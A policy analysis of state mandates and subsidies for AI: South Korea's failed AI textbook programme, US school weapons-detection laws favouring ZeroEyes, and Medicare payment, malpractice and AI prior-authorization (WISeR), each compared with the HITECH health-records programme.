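The preparations cost the public 1.41 trillion won (about $910 million) between 2023 and 2025, according to Herald Business' *Publishers sue state over AI textbook reversal*. By official estimates, subscriptions would have added 336 billion won in 2025 and 1.07 trillion in 2028, with a total of about 2.8 trillion from 2025 to 2028. The ministry told provincial education offices that they were expected to pay, without consulting them first.

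### A rushed launch

Asia Economy's *Board of Audit and Inspection* describes the findings on the programme that the state auditor published in December 2025. After seven internal meetings and no outside consultation, the ministry announced in January 2023 that the textbooks would arrive in 2025. It later held 22 meetings and forums, but never asked pupils, parents or teachers whether they wanted the textbooks, when to introduce them or whether to make them compulsory.

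In August 2023 the ministry invited publishers to submit products, but it did not give them key technical standards until December. Publishers had to redesign systems they had already begun to build. Rest of World reports a comparison by Kang Kyung-sook, a member of parliament who opposed the programme:

| Stage | Printed textbook | AI textbook |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Development | 18 months | 12 months |
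| Review | 9 months | 3 months |
| Preparation for schools | 6 months | 3 months |
| Total | 33 months | 18 months |

The ministry therefore allowed little more than half the usual time for a much more complicated product. Its plan had promised about six months of teacher testing before the launch, but the auditor found that the ministry had held no pilot. It did schedule a short trial for January 2025, then changed the dates three times because choosing textbooks and negotiating fees took longer than expected, according to Asia Economy's *AI Textbook Pilot Operation Date Changed Three Times*.

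Opposition had been growing for months. A parents' petition against the textbooks gathered 56,505 signatures in May and June 2024, the Friedrich Naumann Foundation reports. Provincial education leaders asked the ministry to slow down, and it dropped Korean and home economics from the plan and delayed social studies and science to 2027, according to World Education Blog's *AI textbooks to arrive in Korea*. But the ministry kept the March 2025 date for the first subjects, and in November 2024 it was still issuing instructions that assumed every school would have to choose an AI textbook.

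President Yoon Suk Yeol, whose government had made the textbooks its main education reform, declared martial law in December 2024, and parliament impeached him. Parliament also passed a bill to remove the textbooks' legal status, but the acting president vetoed it. In January 2025, two months before the launch, the ministry let each school decide whether to use them that year.

### How pupils and teachers used them

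About 37% of schools adopted the textbooks for the first semester. Even in those schools, only 8.1% of pupils used them on ten or more days between March and the end of May, and an average of 60% never logged in. The share who never logged in was highest in first-year high school English, at 72.8%.

The auditor also surveyed 513 English and maths teachers in July, after a full semester, and found that 85.5% had never used the textbooks or had stopped. The most common reason, given by 53% of the teachers who weren't using them, was that the AI textbook was just a digital copy of the printed one and offered little benefit.

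Ko Ho-dam, a high school pupil on Jeju Island, told Rest of World that technical problems had delayed all of his classes and that the lessons did not match his level. A maths teacher said it was hard to monitor pupils' progress and that the work had clearly been rushed. Others complained about factual errors and more screen time.

Some teachers liked the textbooks. Kim Cha-myung, who teaches at a primary school near Seoul, found that they saved time and helped struggling pupils, who enjoyed the prizes and game-like exercises. In a survey by the publishers and their trade association, more than 75% of teachers who actively used the textbooks found them useful, according to Financial News' *75% of Teachers Who Used AIDT "Helpful for Classes"* (2025). But teachers who find a product useless tend to stop using it, so a survey of active users will make it look better than it is. The auditor's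 survey suggests that active users were a small minority.

### Product, timetable or politics?

Politics best explains why the law changed, and it also affected which schools adopted the textbooks. In Daegu, a conservative city that had voted heavily for Yoon, adoption reached 98% in some subjects, compared with 8% in liberal Sejong, according to the news site Seoulz. But the programme was doing badly before parliament ended it, and party politics does not explain why most pupils at schools that had chosen the textbooks never logged in.

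The timetable explains much of that. Publishers had to build before they knew the technical standards, and teachers had little time to prepare. In a December 2024 survey by a teachers' union, 98.5% of 2,626 respondents said their training so far was inadequate. The union had sued the education minister over the programme, so its members may have been unusually hostile to it, but the low use later on suggests their complaint had merit.

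The product is harder to judge separately, because the schedule probably made it worse. Some faults, such as technical failures and wrong facts, looked fixable. The teachers' main complaint was more serious, because the ministry had said the same of the old digital textbooks and AI was supposed to fix the problem. If the adopting schools were of average size, 40% of pupils in 37% of schools is about 15% of all pupils in those grades, which is close to the old textbooks' log-in rates. The comparison is rough because the grades, subjects and periods differ, but it suggests that the AI version attracted few additional pupils.

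Kim thought the programme failed because the government rushed it instead of testing it and expanding gradually. This is the most convincing explanation, although a slower launch might only have shown sooner that teachers did not want the product. Parliament acted after one semester, so publishers could not show whether a second version would do better.

### What it cost to reverse the requirement

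Lee Jae Myung won the 2025 presidential election after promising to end the policy. On August 4, his party passed the new law without the opposition's support. Choi (2025), in *South Korea pulls plug on AI textbooks*, reports that the law limited textbooks to printed books and e-books and excluded "learning support software using intelligent information technology". The ministry had used almost the same phrase in 2023 to include AI textbooks in the definition of a textbook.

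The software remained legal as supplementary material, but schools lost their main source of money for it. Adoption fell to 19%, or 2,095 schools, in the semester that began in September. Some schools might have stopped using it anyway after a bad first term, so the change in law may not account for the whole decline.

Korean schools could drop their AI systems more easily than a hospital could replace its EHR. The schools paid by subscription, still had printed textbooks, and had at most a few months of pupils' data in the new systems. If Congress had repealed HITECH in 2015, most hospitals would have kept their EHRs because they could no longer work without them. The Korean requirement ended before schools became that dependent on the AI systems.

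For publishers, the loss of a national requirement could ruin the whole investment. The ministry's proposed pricing method shows why. It divided the cost of a textbook by its expected years of use and by the number of pupils a publisher could expect, assuming that publishers shared all 400,000 or so pupils in a grade equally:

**Annual fee per pupil = total cost ÷ years of use ÷ expected pupils**

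Suppose a publisher spends 8 billion won on a textbook that will last four years. With 80,000 pupils, it breaks even by charging 25,000 won per pupil a year. If only 37% of those pupils subscribe, it must charge about 67,600 won, and at 19% about 131,600 won, more than five times the original fee. Much of the cost of software comes before the first sale, so serving fewer schools does not reduce it.

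In June 2026 more than ten publishers sued the government for about 200 billion won ($129 million). They argue they hired staff and built products because the government had promised a market. Their case has some support, since the auditor found that officials told publishers in October 2023 that every school would have to adopt the textbooks. The government can reply that the textbooks had been controversial from the start and that a company takes a risk when it depends on one president's policy. A court will also have to decide how much each publisher lost, and the figure of 800 billion won is the industry's own estimate.

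*AI textbook publishers sue government for damages, three years after policy launch* (Hong, 2026) reports that two of the companies thought to have lost the most, Chunjae Education and Mirae N, are preparing separate suits. Publishers, teachers, parents and pupils had already brought a constitutional challenge to the new law in November 2025, but expect to wait at least two years for a ruling. The companies that sued in June agreed to keep quiet about the suit because they still sell to the ministry and to schools.

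Herald Business reports that Chunjae's textbook company began job cuts that could affect hundreds of workers, and that Woongjin Thinkbig left the AI textbook business. *AI교육 외치는 정부, 에듀테크는 푸대접* (박, 2026) reports that in the first nine months of 2026 Visang Education spent 37.3% less on research than a year earlier and i-Scream Media 66% less, although sales and profits rose at both. Some of that fall is normal when a large project ends. But a supplier that has lost money by relying on one government promise will probably want a guarantee or a higher price before it relies on another.

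EHR vendors faced less of this risk under HITECH because many hospitals would have bought an EHR anyway, whereas most of the demand for the Korean publishers' products came from Korean law.

### Gun detection laws that only ZeroEyes could satisfy

ZeroEyes, a company that military veterans founded after the school shooting in Parkland, Florida, sells software that looks for guns in images from school security cameras. When it finds one, the company's staff, who are former police officers and veterans, check the image before alerting the school and the police. The software can detect only visible guns, so it will not find a pistol in a backpack.

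In February 2024 the company's chief strategy officer demonstrated the product to a Kansas legislative committee that was working on the school budget. Adam Thomas, a Republican legislator, first proposed naming ZeroEyes in the law. The final version offered up to $5 million in grants and left out the name but kept criteria that the company had promoted to lawmakers, as Lieb and Hanna (2024), in *Just 1 company appears to meet requirements in several states*, report. Among other things, the software had to:

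- have a patent
- hold a federal designation as anti-terrorism technology
- comply with certain security industry standards
- already be in use in at least 30 states
- recognise three broad classes of firearm, with at least 300 subclasses and 2,000 permutations.

These criteria are weak evidence of how well the software protects pupils. A patent shows that an invention is new, and the 30-state rule measures how widely a company has sold its product. Software could distinguish 300 classes of firearm and still miss a gun in poor light or mistake an umbrella for a rifle. None of these criteria sets a maximum rate for missed guns or false alarms.

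The 30-state rule also favours whichever company is already ahead. Each state that pays for ZeroEyes makes it easier for the company to meet similar rules in other states, while a new competitor cannot meet them however good its product is. ZeroEyes' rival Omnilert was in hundreds of schools but not in 30 states, and was still waiting for a patent and the federal designation.

Kansas lawmakers wrote one vendor's existing features and sales record into the conditions for funding. Under HITECH, any vendor could try to pass the published certification tests, although the certification had serious faults and two vendors abused it.

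Sam Alaimo, a founder of ZeroEyes, denied that the company had bought this treatment, saying, "We're not paying legislators to write us into their bills." He said lawmakers who used such criteria were researching the products and making sure schools got a vetted one. Kristey Williams, the Republican who chaired the committee, argued that ZeroEyes was unique and that pupils' safety could not wait for ordinary bidding. VA gave a similar reason for buying Cerner's EHR without competition.

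Governor Laura Kelly removed the criteria in May 2024 but kept the $5 million for school safety. She was concerned that they would have turned the programme "into a no-bid contract", according to Insurance Journal. She also wanted schools to be free to buy other things, such as communications equipment or more security staff. Jason Stoddard, who chairs a national group of school safety directors, praised AI weapons detection but thought it was probably not the priority for 95% of American schools.

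Kansas later required competitive bidding and still ended up with ZeroEyes, which gives some support to Williams's judgement of the product. But lawmakers had not tested that judgement in 2024, and a company that has to compete has more reason to offer a good price.

Kansas was one of several states with such legislation. Michigan and Utah had passed laws in 2023 under which only ZeroEyes appeared to qualify, and Florida, Iowa and Missouri passed similar ones in 2024. Several of these relied on the federal anti-terrorism designation, which comes from a 2002 law that limits companies' liability. Ross Wilburn, a Democratic legislator in Iowa, objected that Congress had meant the designation to encourage companies to develop technology, not to give one of them an advantage.

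Iowa amended its bill so that companies did not need the designation until July 1, 2025, which gave competitors about a year to obtain it. This was an improvement, because any company can apply for a designation, whereas winning customers in 30 states can take many years. But the timing still depended on how fast a federal department handled applications. Legislators in Colorado and Wisconsin removed the designation from their bills.

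### Georgia's bill to put detectors in every school

Georgia's 2026 proposal to require weapons detection at the main entrances of all public schools was far broader than a grant programme. Chuck Efstration, the Republican majority leader in the state House, wrote the bill after four people died in a shooting in September 2024 at Apalachee High School, in the area he represents. The House passed it by 151 votes to 11, according to FOX 5 Atlanta's *Georgia bills*.

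The bill did not favour one vendor. The House version, the Georgia General Assembly's *House Bill 1023 (Committee Substitute)* (2026), accepted any technology that detected weapons by electronic, visual or analytical means. A Senate committee's version, the Georgia General Assembly's *Substitute to HB 1023* (2026), added "olfactory, or other means", apparently to allow dogs, and moved the start from July 2027 to January 2028. Neither version set a standard of accuracy, so a school could comply with a poor system as long as it was at the required entrance. Like Minnesota's EHR mandate, both versions had no penalty for failing to comply.

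The main objection was money. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2026) reported that the bill provided no funding, and that Efstration expected schools to pay with their state security grants of about $50,000 a year. Many districts already spend those grants on school police. House budget writers proposed borrowing another $50 million, or about $22,000 for each of Georgia's roughly 2,300 public schools.

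A detection system can cost $10,000 or more, according to Insurance Journal's *Georgia Could Become First State With Weapons Detection in All Public Schools* (2026), but the staff may cost more than the equipment. Suppose a school has two entrances and puts two people at each for an hour every morning. At $25 an hour over 180 school days, the staff would cost $18,000 a year, or $90,000 over five years, compared with $20,000 for two of the cheapest systems. The staff figures are illustrative, but a single grant to buy equipment would not cover these wages.

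The bill did not pass the Senate, according to Xtract One, a company that sells detection systems, in *While Georgia’s HB 1023 Did Not Pass the Senate*. LegiList's *HB 1023* (2026) lists the bill's last action on March 31. Similar bills in South Carolina and Rhode Island had not reached a full vote by late March, according to Blad's *States Push AI Weapons Detection as Part of School Safety* (2026). A Tennessee legislator had proposed grants for pilot projects, which would have let schools try the technology before any requirement.

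### How accurate are the detectors?

There is little rigorous research on whether weapons detectors prevent school shootings. Atlanta's school district spent more than $4 million on new walk-through systems in 2021, and its police chief said the number of guns found in schools fell from 32 in the year before to four by March of the 2025–26 school year. Pupils may have stopped bringing guns because they expected a search. But the later figure covers only part of a year, and neither figure includes guns the detectors missed.

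False alarms are common because the walk-through systems react to laptops, ring binders, water bottles and instrument cases. Midtown High School in Atlanta has 1,700 pupils, who usually hold their laptops in the air as they pass through. If a system wrongly flagged one pupil in 20, staff there would check 85 pupils each morning, or make about 15,300 checks a year. If one pupil brought a gun, staff would have to notice it after thousands of harmless alarms. Doctors similarly stop reading drug warnings after seeing too many needless ones. A school can reduce false alarms by making the detector less sensitive, but the detector will then miss more weapons.

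Camera systems can also be wrong, and the consequences can be worse because a false alarm may bring armed police. In October 2025, officers in Baltimore County, Maryland, handcuffed a pupil after a detection system flagged his crumpled Doritos bag as a possible gun.

Even an accurate detector can miss a gun if staff make a mistake or a pupil uses another entrance. In April 2024, a pupil at a Dallas school shot a classmate after passing through metal detectors, and school police blamed human error for the lapse. A year later, a pupil at the same school shot four people after a classmate let him in through a locked side door. But detectors do find guns. In March 2026, one led police in Nashville to a loaded handgun in a 17-year-old's backpack.

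Schools have also had trouble getting reliable information from vendors. The Federal Trade Commission accused Evolv, a leading maker of walk-through systems, of misrepresenting how well some of its products worked. Evolv settled without admitting wrongdoing, agreed to change its marketing and offered 65 school districts the chance to end their contracts early. Only five accepted. The other 60 may have been satisfied, or may have kept an imperfect system to avoid explaining its removal to parents.

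Schools in Georgia are still spending on security even though the state's bill failed. In August 2026, Houston County planned to spend nearly $3 million on metal detectors, guards and other measures at its middle and high schools (Sheffield, 2026, *Houston County Schools to spend nearly $3 million on new safety measures*). Because the state did not require these measures, the district could leave out its primary schools.

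## Should governments pay or require clinicians to use AI?

A general subsidy for clinical AI would be hard to justify. Many American hospitals already buy the tools that save them money, and the evidence for other tools varies too much for one programme to reward them all. It would be easier to justify paying for improvements in patients' health, whatever tools doctors use, and helping small hospitals that can't afford to install and check AI. The federal government has moved roughly in that direction and has avoided requiring doctors to use AI. But doctors may still end up with little choice, since courts could come to treat working without AI as negligent, and in 2026 Medicare began using AI in six states to help decide which treatments it pays for.

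### A "meaningful use" programme for AI

In April 2025 two radiologists, Richard Heller and Nina Kottler, proposed that the government copy HITECH. Both are executives at Radiology Partners, a company whose doctors interpret scans. Stempniak's *Feds should take page from EHRs* reports their argument that AI, like EHRs, has "high upfront costs but long-term benefits to the system". A practice must pay for the software now, while much of the benefit may go to patients and insurers years later.

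Heller and Kottler propose paying providers to adopt AI, with payments that shrink each year, as under HITECH. They also want the programme to ensure that AI products exchange data and that doctors use them responsibly. The Health Tech Investment Act, a bill in Congress, would speed up Medicare payment for AI, but Heller and Kottler think it is too narrow because it covers only the technical part of the fee in hospital outpatient departments.

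Radiology Partners would probably gain from such a programme, which is a reason to ask which benefits go to others. A tool that lets a radiologist read 10% more scans an hour may pay for itself through extra fees, without a subsidy. A tool that finds early bone loss on a scan ordered for another reason may spare an insurer the cost of a broken hip ten years later but earn the radiologist nothing. The argument for a subsidy applies only to the second tool.

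Li, Navathe and Zhang (2025), in *Aligning incentives*, also cite meaningful use as a precedent for paying doctors to adopt AI. They suggest letting doctors bill for the time they spend acting on an AI warning, or paying bonuses for better care in areas where AI finds problems. But they would first want evidence that the AI improves efficiency or patients' health.

### What the health department asked, and what it heard

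In December 2025 the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) asked the public how it could speed up the use of AI in clinical care. HHS listed ten questions in the Federal Register and named three ways it could act: regulation, payment and research funding. It received 7,330 comments. HHS was wary of simply adding payments, writing that when the government pays a fee for each service, covering a new technology rarely reduces total spending.

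Device makers mainly wanted Medicare to pay. Their trade association, AdvaMed (2026), blamed outdated laws and complained that CMS had spent eight years asking for comments on digital medicine while doing little. A group of nonprofit health plans preferred to tie payment to results, according to Healthcare Innovation's *What Clinical Groups Told HHS They Need to Accelerate AI Adoption* (2026). The group also wanted to protect early adopters who had followed federal guidance in good faith from having to repay Medicare.

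Hospitals and doctors were at least as concerned about liability. The American Hospital Association said unclear liability was a significant barrier, partly because developers keep some details of their algorithms secret. A society of heart specialists pointed out that a doctor may be responsible for a decision influenced by a tool the doctor did not design, test or choose. The Medical Group Management Association, which represents doctors' practices, wanted to keep the AI disclosures in certified EHRs. In its January 2026 poll of 328 practice leaders, 56% had no AI policy or governance structure, and 20% had one in place.

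Some groups questioned the goal of faster adoption. EPIC, a privacy group unrelated to the EHR vendor Epic, urged HHS in *Comments of the Electronic Privacy Information Center* (2026) to focus less on speed and more on protecting patients. It warned that developers' demand for data increases the risk of leaks, and that insurers can use AI to deny care.

These replies give only limited support for a meaningful use programme. A bonus would help a practice buy software, but it would not settle who pays when the software is wrong or show how well the developer tested it.

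### What the government has done since

HHS officials said in June 2026 that the comments showed a need for better coordination between agencies, help implementing AI, and ways to judge a tool's quality. *Accelerating the Adoption of Clinical AI* (HHS, 2026) also describes research that HHS is funding. The most ambitious project, ADVOCATE, supports teams building an AI agent that would diagnose problems and change prescriptions for patients with heart failure. Separate software would help people supervise the agent. Health systems will test the technology in randomised trials before anyone decides whether to use it nationally.

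In July 2026, CMS proposed a new payment category for diagnostic software, with 36 billing codes. Becker's *CMS floats new Medicare payment category for AI diagnostic software* explains why the agency has found it hard to set prices. CMS's method adds up the cost of supplies, equipment and staff time, but the value of this software lies mostly in an algorithm. Some vendors also charge for each use, which could encourage unnecessary use. According to *Trump's roadmap to paying for medical AI* (Bettelheim, 2026), Medicare recognised software as a medical service in its November payment rule, but CMS is still working out what some of these services are worth.

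CMS is also testing a different approach, ACCESS, which pays organisations to manage chronic conditions using technology. Healthcare Innovation's *CMS to Test ‘Outcome-Aligned Payments’ for Tech-Supported Care* reports that participating organisations receive regular payments but get the full amount only if patients reach measurable goals. Landi (2026) reports in *CMS extends ACCESS model to more chronic conditions* that the ten-year programme has already expanded to more conditions.

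ACCESS is much closer to a performance standard than HITECH was. An organisation that has to lower patients' blood pressure can use an AI coach, a nurse or both, and it has no reason to pay for AI that doesn't help. But the goals depend on each patient's condition at the start. People often join a programme when their blood pressure is unusually high, and some would have a lower reading a few months later without any help. Unless CMS compares these patients with similar ones outside the programme, it could pay for improvements that the organisation did not cause.

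In November 2026 CMS published an eight-page roadmap for clinical AI that relies heavily on this kind of payment. CMS would start with lower-risk uses and allow AI more autonomy as evidence accumulates. The test for AI is whether care is "better than today", which is sensible because human care also includes errors and delays. Bettelheim reports that officials were careful not to require adoption.

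### The case for paying

Doctors have been slow to use the AI tools they can bill insurers for separately. According to the Bipartisan Policy Center (2026), a Washington think tank, only two AI tools each appeared in more than 10,000 of the billions of commercial insurance claims between 2018 and June 2023. In Medicare, only three tools reached more than 10,000 patients between 2018 and 2023. Yet by July 2025 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had authorised more than 1,250 medical devices that use AI.

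The way Medicare pays may explain part of this gap. Suppose an AI coach helps patients with diabetes so well that they need 200 fewer appointments a year. If the practice earns $100 per appointment, it loses $20,000 a year and also has to pay for the coach, while Medicare and the patients benefit. *Payment for Clinical AI* (2026), from PHTI, a research institute that evaluates health technology, argues that paying for clinicians' time and activities discourages investment in tools that could transform care.

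Small hospitals have a further problem because much of the cost of AI is fixed. If it costs $100,000 a year to connect a tool and monitor its errors, a hospital that uses it on 200,000 scans a year spends 50 cents a scan, while a rural hospital with 10,000 scans spends $10. The Bipartisan Policy Center reports that AI use is much higher in wealthy urban areas and near academic medical centres. The cost of AI could therefore widen the gap between urban and rural hospitals that already exists in EHR use. Helping small hospitals install and monitor AI would address this more directly than a bonus for everyone.

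### The case against paying

The slow growth in claims is a poor guide to how much AI clinicians use. Medicare doesn't pay separately for most AI, many billing codes don't distinguish it from other services, and the figures end in 2023. More recent evidence suggests that use is widespread. Most of Epic's customers already use some of its AI, and Bettelheim describes AI in December 2026 as "becoming ubiquitous" in clinical settings. Neither shows how often doctors use the tools or for how many patients. But a bonus for adopting any AI would mostly pay hospitals for something they had already done, and such payments were also a large part of HITECH's cost.

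Much of this early use is administrative. According to Bettelheim, health systems favour tools for tasks such as billing because the savings are more reliable. They need little encouragement to buy these tools. Hughes (2026), in *AI will inflate healthcare costs before lowering them, Oz says*, reports that Mehmet Oz, the head of CMS, expects AI to "turbocharge" medical billing and raise costs in the short term. Oz thinks the later savings will be worth it, but RAND's forecast of savings from EHRs is a reason for caution.

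The evidence also differs greatly from one tool to another, and a single payment for "using AI" would not reflect those differences. In a study that HHS officials described, an AI coach for people at risk of diabetes did no worse than a human coach. AI scribes had modest benefits in randomised trials, while Epic's first sepsis model missed most cases.

Medicare made this mistake in 2001, when it began paying for software that marks suspicious areas on mammograms. Use of the software spread, but large studies found that it did not make diagnosis more accurate (Fooken, Kalay and Uyanik, 2026, *When Better Artificial Intelligence Widens the Adoption Gap in Health Care*). Medicare can also overpay for work that AI speeds up. If AI cuts a 20-minute task to five minutes and Medicare keeps paying for 20, the practice keeps the savings and taxpayers get none.

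### Why doctors might support AI and later oppose it

Fooken and colleagues' main contribution is a mathematical model of who gains as AI improves. In it, a payer such as Medicare chooses the share of cases in which it switches coverage to care that uses AI (adoption). It also chooses the share of those cases that a professional must still interpret and report on for a fee (the review requirement). The doctors and practices that earn these fees try to influence the payer.

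AI changes a practice's income by

**gain = savings from AI − margin per review × reviews lost**

The table shows an imaginary practice that interprets 100 X-rays. It saves $10 on each X-ray that AI helps with and earns a $20 margin on each report. The margin is the fee minus the value of the professional's time. The practice runs the AI itself, so it keeps the savings even when AI replaces the report.

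| AI's capability | X-rays it helps with | Reports it replaces | Savings | Lost margin | Practice's gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Low | 50 | 0 | $500 | $0 | $500 |
| Medium | 100 | 20 | $1,000 | $400 | $600 |
| High | 100 | 80 | $1,000 | $1,600 | −$600 |

The practice gains when AI helps with its work but loses once AI replaces enough of that work. The practice would therefore support the first two systems and oppose the third, even if the third were best for patients.

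If an independent body sets the review requirement at the level best for patients but the practice can still influence adoption, the payer will use AI too widely while the practice gains from it and too little once the practice loses. With the most capable AI in the table, the practice loses $6 per X-ray. A payer that cared equally about a dollar for providers and a dollar for patients would stop expanding its use of AI when one more case was still worth $6 to patients. As AI improves further, the practice's loss grows, and so does the benefit patients miss. This is the adoption gap in the paper's title.

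If the practice can influence both decisions, the payer requires more reviews than patients would choose to pay for. The extra fees compensate the practice, which then accepts wider use of AI. Patients get AI but also pay for reports whose health benefits are worth less than their price.

The model implies that neither decision should depend on people whose income is at stake. Even if doctors still influence adoption, having an independent body do the reviews usually leaves patients better off, unless adoption falls far too low. How doctors are paid also matters. Danish hospital radiologists receive a salary, so they lose no fee when AI reports on a normal X-ray.

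This is a theory without new data, and it does not claim that money explains any particular decision. American radiologists' organisations did support assistive AI in 2020 while opposing AI that interprets scans without a doctor's confirmation. But they argued that the performance of such AI might vary between hospitals, which would be a good reason for review whatever the fee. The model also leaves out lobbying by AI companies. As ZeroEyes showed in Kansas, vendors can push a government towards buying too much AI as well as too little.

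### How malpractice law could make AI compulsory

Doctors can also come under pressure to use AI without a new statute. Patients who sue for malpractice must show that their doctor fell below professional standards of skill and diligence. Courts look at medical records, professional guidelines and expert testimony, so the standard can change as medicine does.

Froomkin, Kerr and Pineau argued in *When AIs Outperform Doctors* (2019) that the standard of care would eventually include AI. In their view, once a system was clearly better than doctors at diagnosing a disease, a doctor who missed a tumour without consulting it could be negligent. Courts can also require a practice before most doctors adopt it. In *Helling v. Carey* (1974), Washington State's supreme court found eye doctors negligent for not giving a young patient a simple glaucoma test, although few of their colleagues tested people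 of that age.

The pressure could be strong even if such lawsuits were rare. If a practice expected to lose one extra $500,000 case every 20 years because it lacked an AI tool, the risk would cost it an average of $25,000 a year. It would save money by buying any tool that removed the risk for less. Malpractice insurers could make the same calculation and charge higher premiums to practices without AI.

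Froomkin and colleagues worried that if hospitals left diagnosis to machines, fewer doctors would keep the skills to check them, and there would be less new human judgement from which to train better systems. They wanted the law to preserve a meaningful role for doctors. Unlike the usual objection to a mandate, their concern applies even if the AI is better than doctors at the time.

So far, the law does not require clinicians to use AI. A 2019 legal analysis cited by Fooken and colleagues found that liability law tends to favour doctors who follow the usual standard of care over those who follow an AI recommendation. That gives doctors a reason to ignore AI when it suggests something unusual. This could change state by state, since malpractice is largely a matter of state law.

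Using AI can create risks of its own. Li and colleagues give the example of a tool that warns an obstetrician that a pregnant patient may develop depression. If the obstetrician has no specialist to refer the patient to, the warning may only make a later lawsuit easier to win. In *It's still 100% on me* (Mansi, Kim and colleagues, 2026), 19 American physicians discussed an imaginary AI tool that recommended drugs. They said that unclear legal responsibility would lead them to avoid using its advice.

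Medicare could pressure hospitals more directly through its conditions of participation, the standards they must meet to receive its payments. The Bipartisan Policy Center notes that these do not yet include requirements specific to AI. CMS could try to add one by regulation, without a new act of Congress, and few hospitals could afford to lose Medicare payments by refusing.

### WISeR, Medicare's AI review of treatment requests

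Medicare has already made some clinicians deal with AI, though as a check on their decisions rather than a tool they use. On January 1, 2026, it began a pilot called WISeR (Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction) in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. Private technology companies use AI to review requests for services that Medicare suspects doctors overuse, such as steroid injections for back pain, nerve stimulators and skin substitutes for wounds.

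Traditional Medicare had rarely required approval in advance. Doctors in the six states can still treat a patient without it, but a company then reviews the case before Medicare pays. According to the AAMC, which represents American medical schools and teaching hospitals, the pilot excludes emergencies and services whose delay would put patients at substantial risk. Doctors must go through one kind of review or the other, and they cannot choose a different company.

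*AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings* (Hanson, 2026) reports that the companies receive a share of the money Medicare saves when a request does not lead to a paid claim. This gives them a reason to deny requests. As safeguards, CMS requires a human clinician to review every denial, and a company loses its payment for a case if the patient wins an appeal. The payment rule is weak if few patients appeal. For example, if 10% of patients appealed and half of them won, a company would still keep its payment for 95% of denials.

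The trial started badly, and between January and March CMS wrote to four of the six companies about problems including backlogs, missing paperwork and questionable denials. The public learned of these letters only in October, after the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, had sued for the records. *New Records Reveal Problems with Medicare's AI Prior Authorization Experiment* (Cohen, 2026) describes an earlier release of about 1,000 pages containing reports of patient harm and widespread delays. EFF campaigns for limits on automated government decisions, but the letters came from CMS. In *Medicare's AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays* (Tahir, 2026), doctors and patients made similar complaints and called the trial "horrendous".

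Figures from Texas suggest why human review matters. Nonalgorithmic reports that the AI there approved 62% of requests, and that the total rose to 84% after clinicians reviewed the rest. Out of every 1,000 requests, clinicians therefore approved 220 of the 380 that the AI had not. This is less alarming if the AI was only meant to approve the easy cases. But those 220 patients still had to wait for a person to review their request, and patients would probably want to pay for that review.

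WISeR has reduced the use of the services it targets. Neprash and Barnett's *JAMA* study compared the six WISeR states with other states over the first six months. *Prior authorization program decreased utilization of low value care* (Levin-Scherz, 2026) reports that back injections fell by about 15% and the other targeted services by about 20%, while untargeted services did not change significantly. The data come from hospitals and clinics that use Epic. They include patients who are not on Medicare, so the fall among Medicare patients could be larger.

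These results do not show that AI made good decisions. Doctors may have stopped requesting some treatments because the paperwork was not worth the trouble, which could also have happened if people had done all the reviewing. Most of the targeted services have little value for most patients but help some. To judge the pilot, CMS would need to know whether the patients who went without treatment had more pain or needed other care later.

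## Where does the comparison between health records and AI hold, and where does it fail?

EHRs are a good guide to AI that a vendor builds into a hospital's records and routines, but not to AI that a customer can replace in an afternoon. The comparison holds best for certification, because AI systems, like EHRs, can pass a test and then perform badly somewhere else. It is weakest for lock-in, since a model does not have to store its customer's data. A law requiring AI would also carry risks that were small or absent with EHRs, such as a supplier retiring the required model within months.

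Adjerid, in *Insights from Adoption of EMR*, written after a two-day research meeting on AI in health care, argues that what researchers learned from the spread of EHRs "will almost certainly apply" to AI. Poon and colleagues are more cautious. They find that the laws are different now, staff have less capacity to absorb new work, and the technology changes faster. They still draw five lessons for organisations that deploy AI: respect the people who will use it, govern it well, adapt leadership and culture, prepare the workforce, and build for the long term. This is sensible advice for a hospital that has decided to use AI, but a legislator's decision whether to require it depends on whether the causes of trouble after 2009 would also operate with AI.

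### From a deadline to a concentrated market

HITECH's deadlines probably favoured large vendors because hospitals needed a vendor's staff to install the software and expected to keep it for many years. A deadline for AI would have the same effect if suppliers could take on only a few new customers at a time and customers rarely left. That description fits sepsis alerts that technicians must connect to each hospital's EHR, but not a general model used over the internet, whose developer can take on thousands of customers at once if it has enough computing power.

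Sales of general models can still be very concentrated. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (Zhang, Zhang and Xu, 2026) studied OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers buy access to models from nearly every major company. In a typical week, ten model versions earned 88% of the revenue. But a leading version lost half its share within 12 weeks of becoming established, and newer versions from rival companies took about four fifths of what it lost. Epic's share of hospital beds, by contrast, has grown for more than a decade. Winning an early rush of customers matters much less if a supplier has to win them again every few months, but this no longer holds if the law stops them from leaving.

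### From stored data to lock-in

A hospital finds it hard to leave its EHR vendor partly because the vendor's system holds its patients' histories. A model that drafts a letter doesn't need to keep anything, and a developer on OpenRouter can switch models by changing one line of text. AI would lock customers in only if they built up something valuable in the supplier's system that they couldn't take with them, such as years of doctors' corrections to draft notes or a pupil's learning history.

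Buyers on the OpenRouter marketplace can switch models unusually easily. Zhang and colleagues expect companies that have tested a model as part of their own systems to switch more slowly. Even on OpenRouter, the speed varies by task. A leading version's share halves in nine weeks for programming and seven months for role-play, and does not decline at all for translation. Buyers may keep using an older model for translation because it works well enough, not because they are locked in.

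If a hospital buys an AI scribe from its EHR vendor, the vendor can quickly change the model behind it, but the hospital can't easily change vendors. Batt and Appelbaum's review for CEPR describes how companies added billing, data analysis and then AI to EHR platforms. Developers may therefore compete fiercely to supply the models while hospitals remain tied to the company that sells them the finished product. Most laws that require AI would require a finished product, so the EHR experience is more relevant to them than the market for models is.

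### From certification to false assurance

Certification misleads buyers when a product performs differently in use than it did in the test. With EHRs, much of this difference came from how hospitals configured the software. AI adds another cause, because its accuracy can depend on the patients it is used for. Gulamali and colleagues cite research in which the same AI tool reduced deaths from sepsis in one setting and had no effect in another. They also cite a study in which only 61% of hospitals had checked the accuracy of most or all of their AI tools locally, and 44% had checked for bias. If the tools were certified, some of the other hospitals would probably decide they didn't need to check.

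Publishing the test in advance, as the government did for EHRs, is riskier with AI. Prosecutors said eClinicalWorks cheated by typing the test's drug codes into its software. A language model can gain a similar advantage without anyone intending it, if its training text includes the test questions. In *The Price of Intelligence*, Zhu (2026) checked nine benchmarks, or standard tests, that link older models with newer ones, and found a pattern consistent with this kind of contamination in six.

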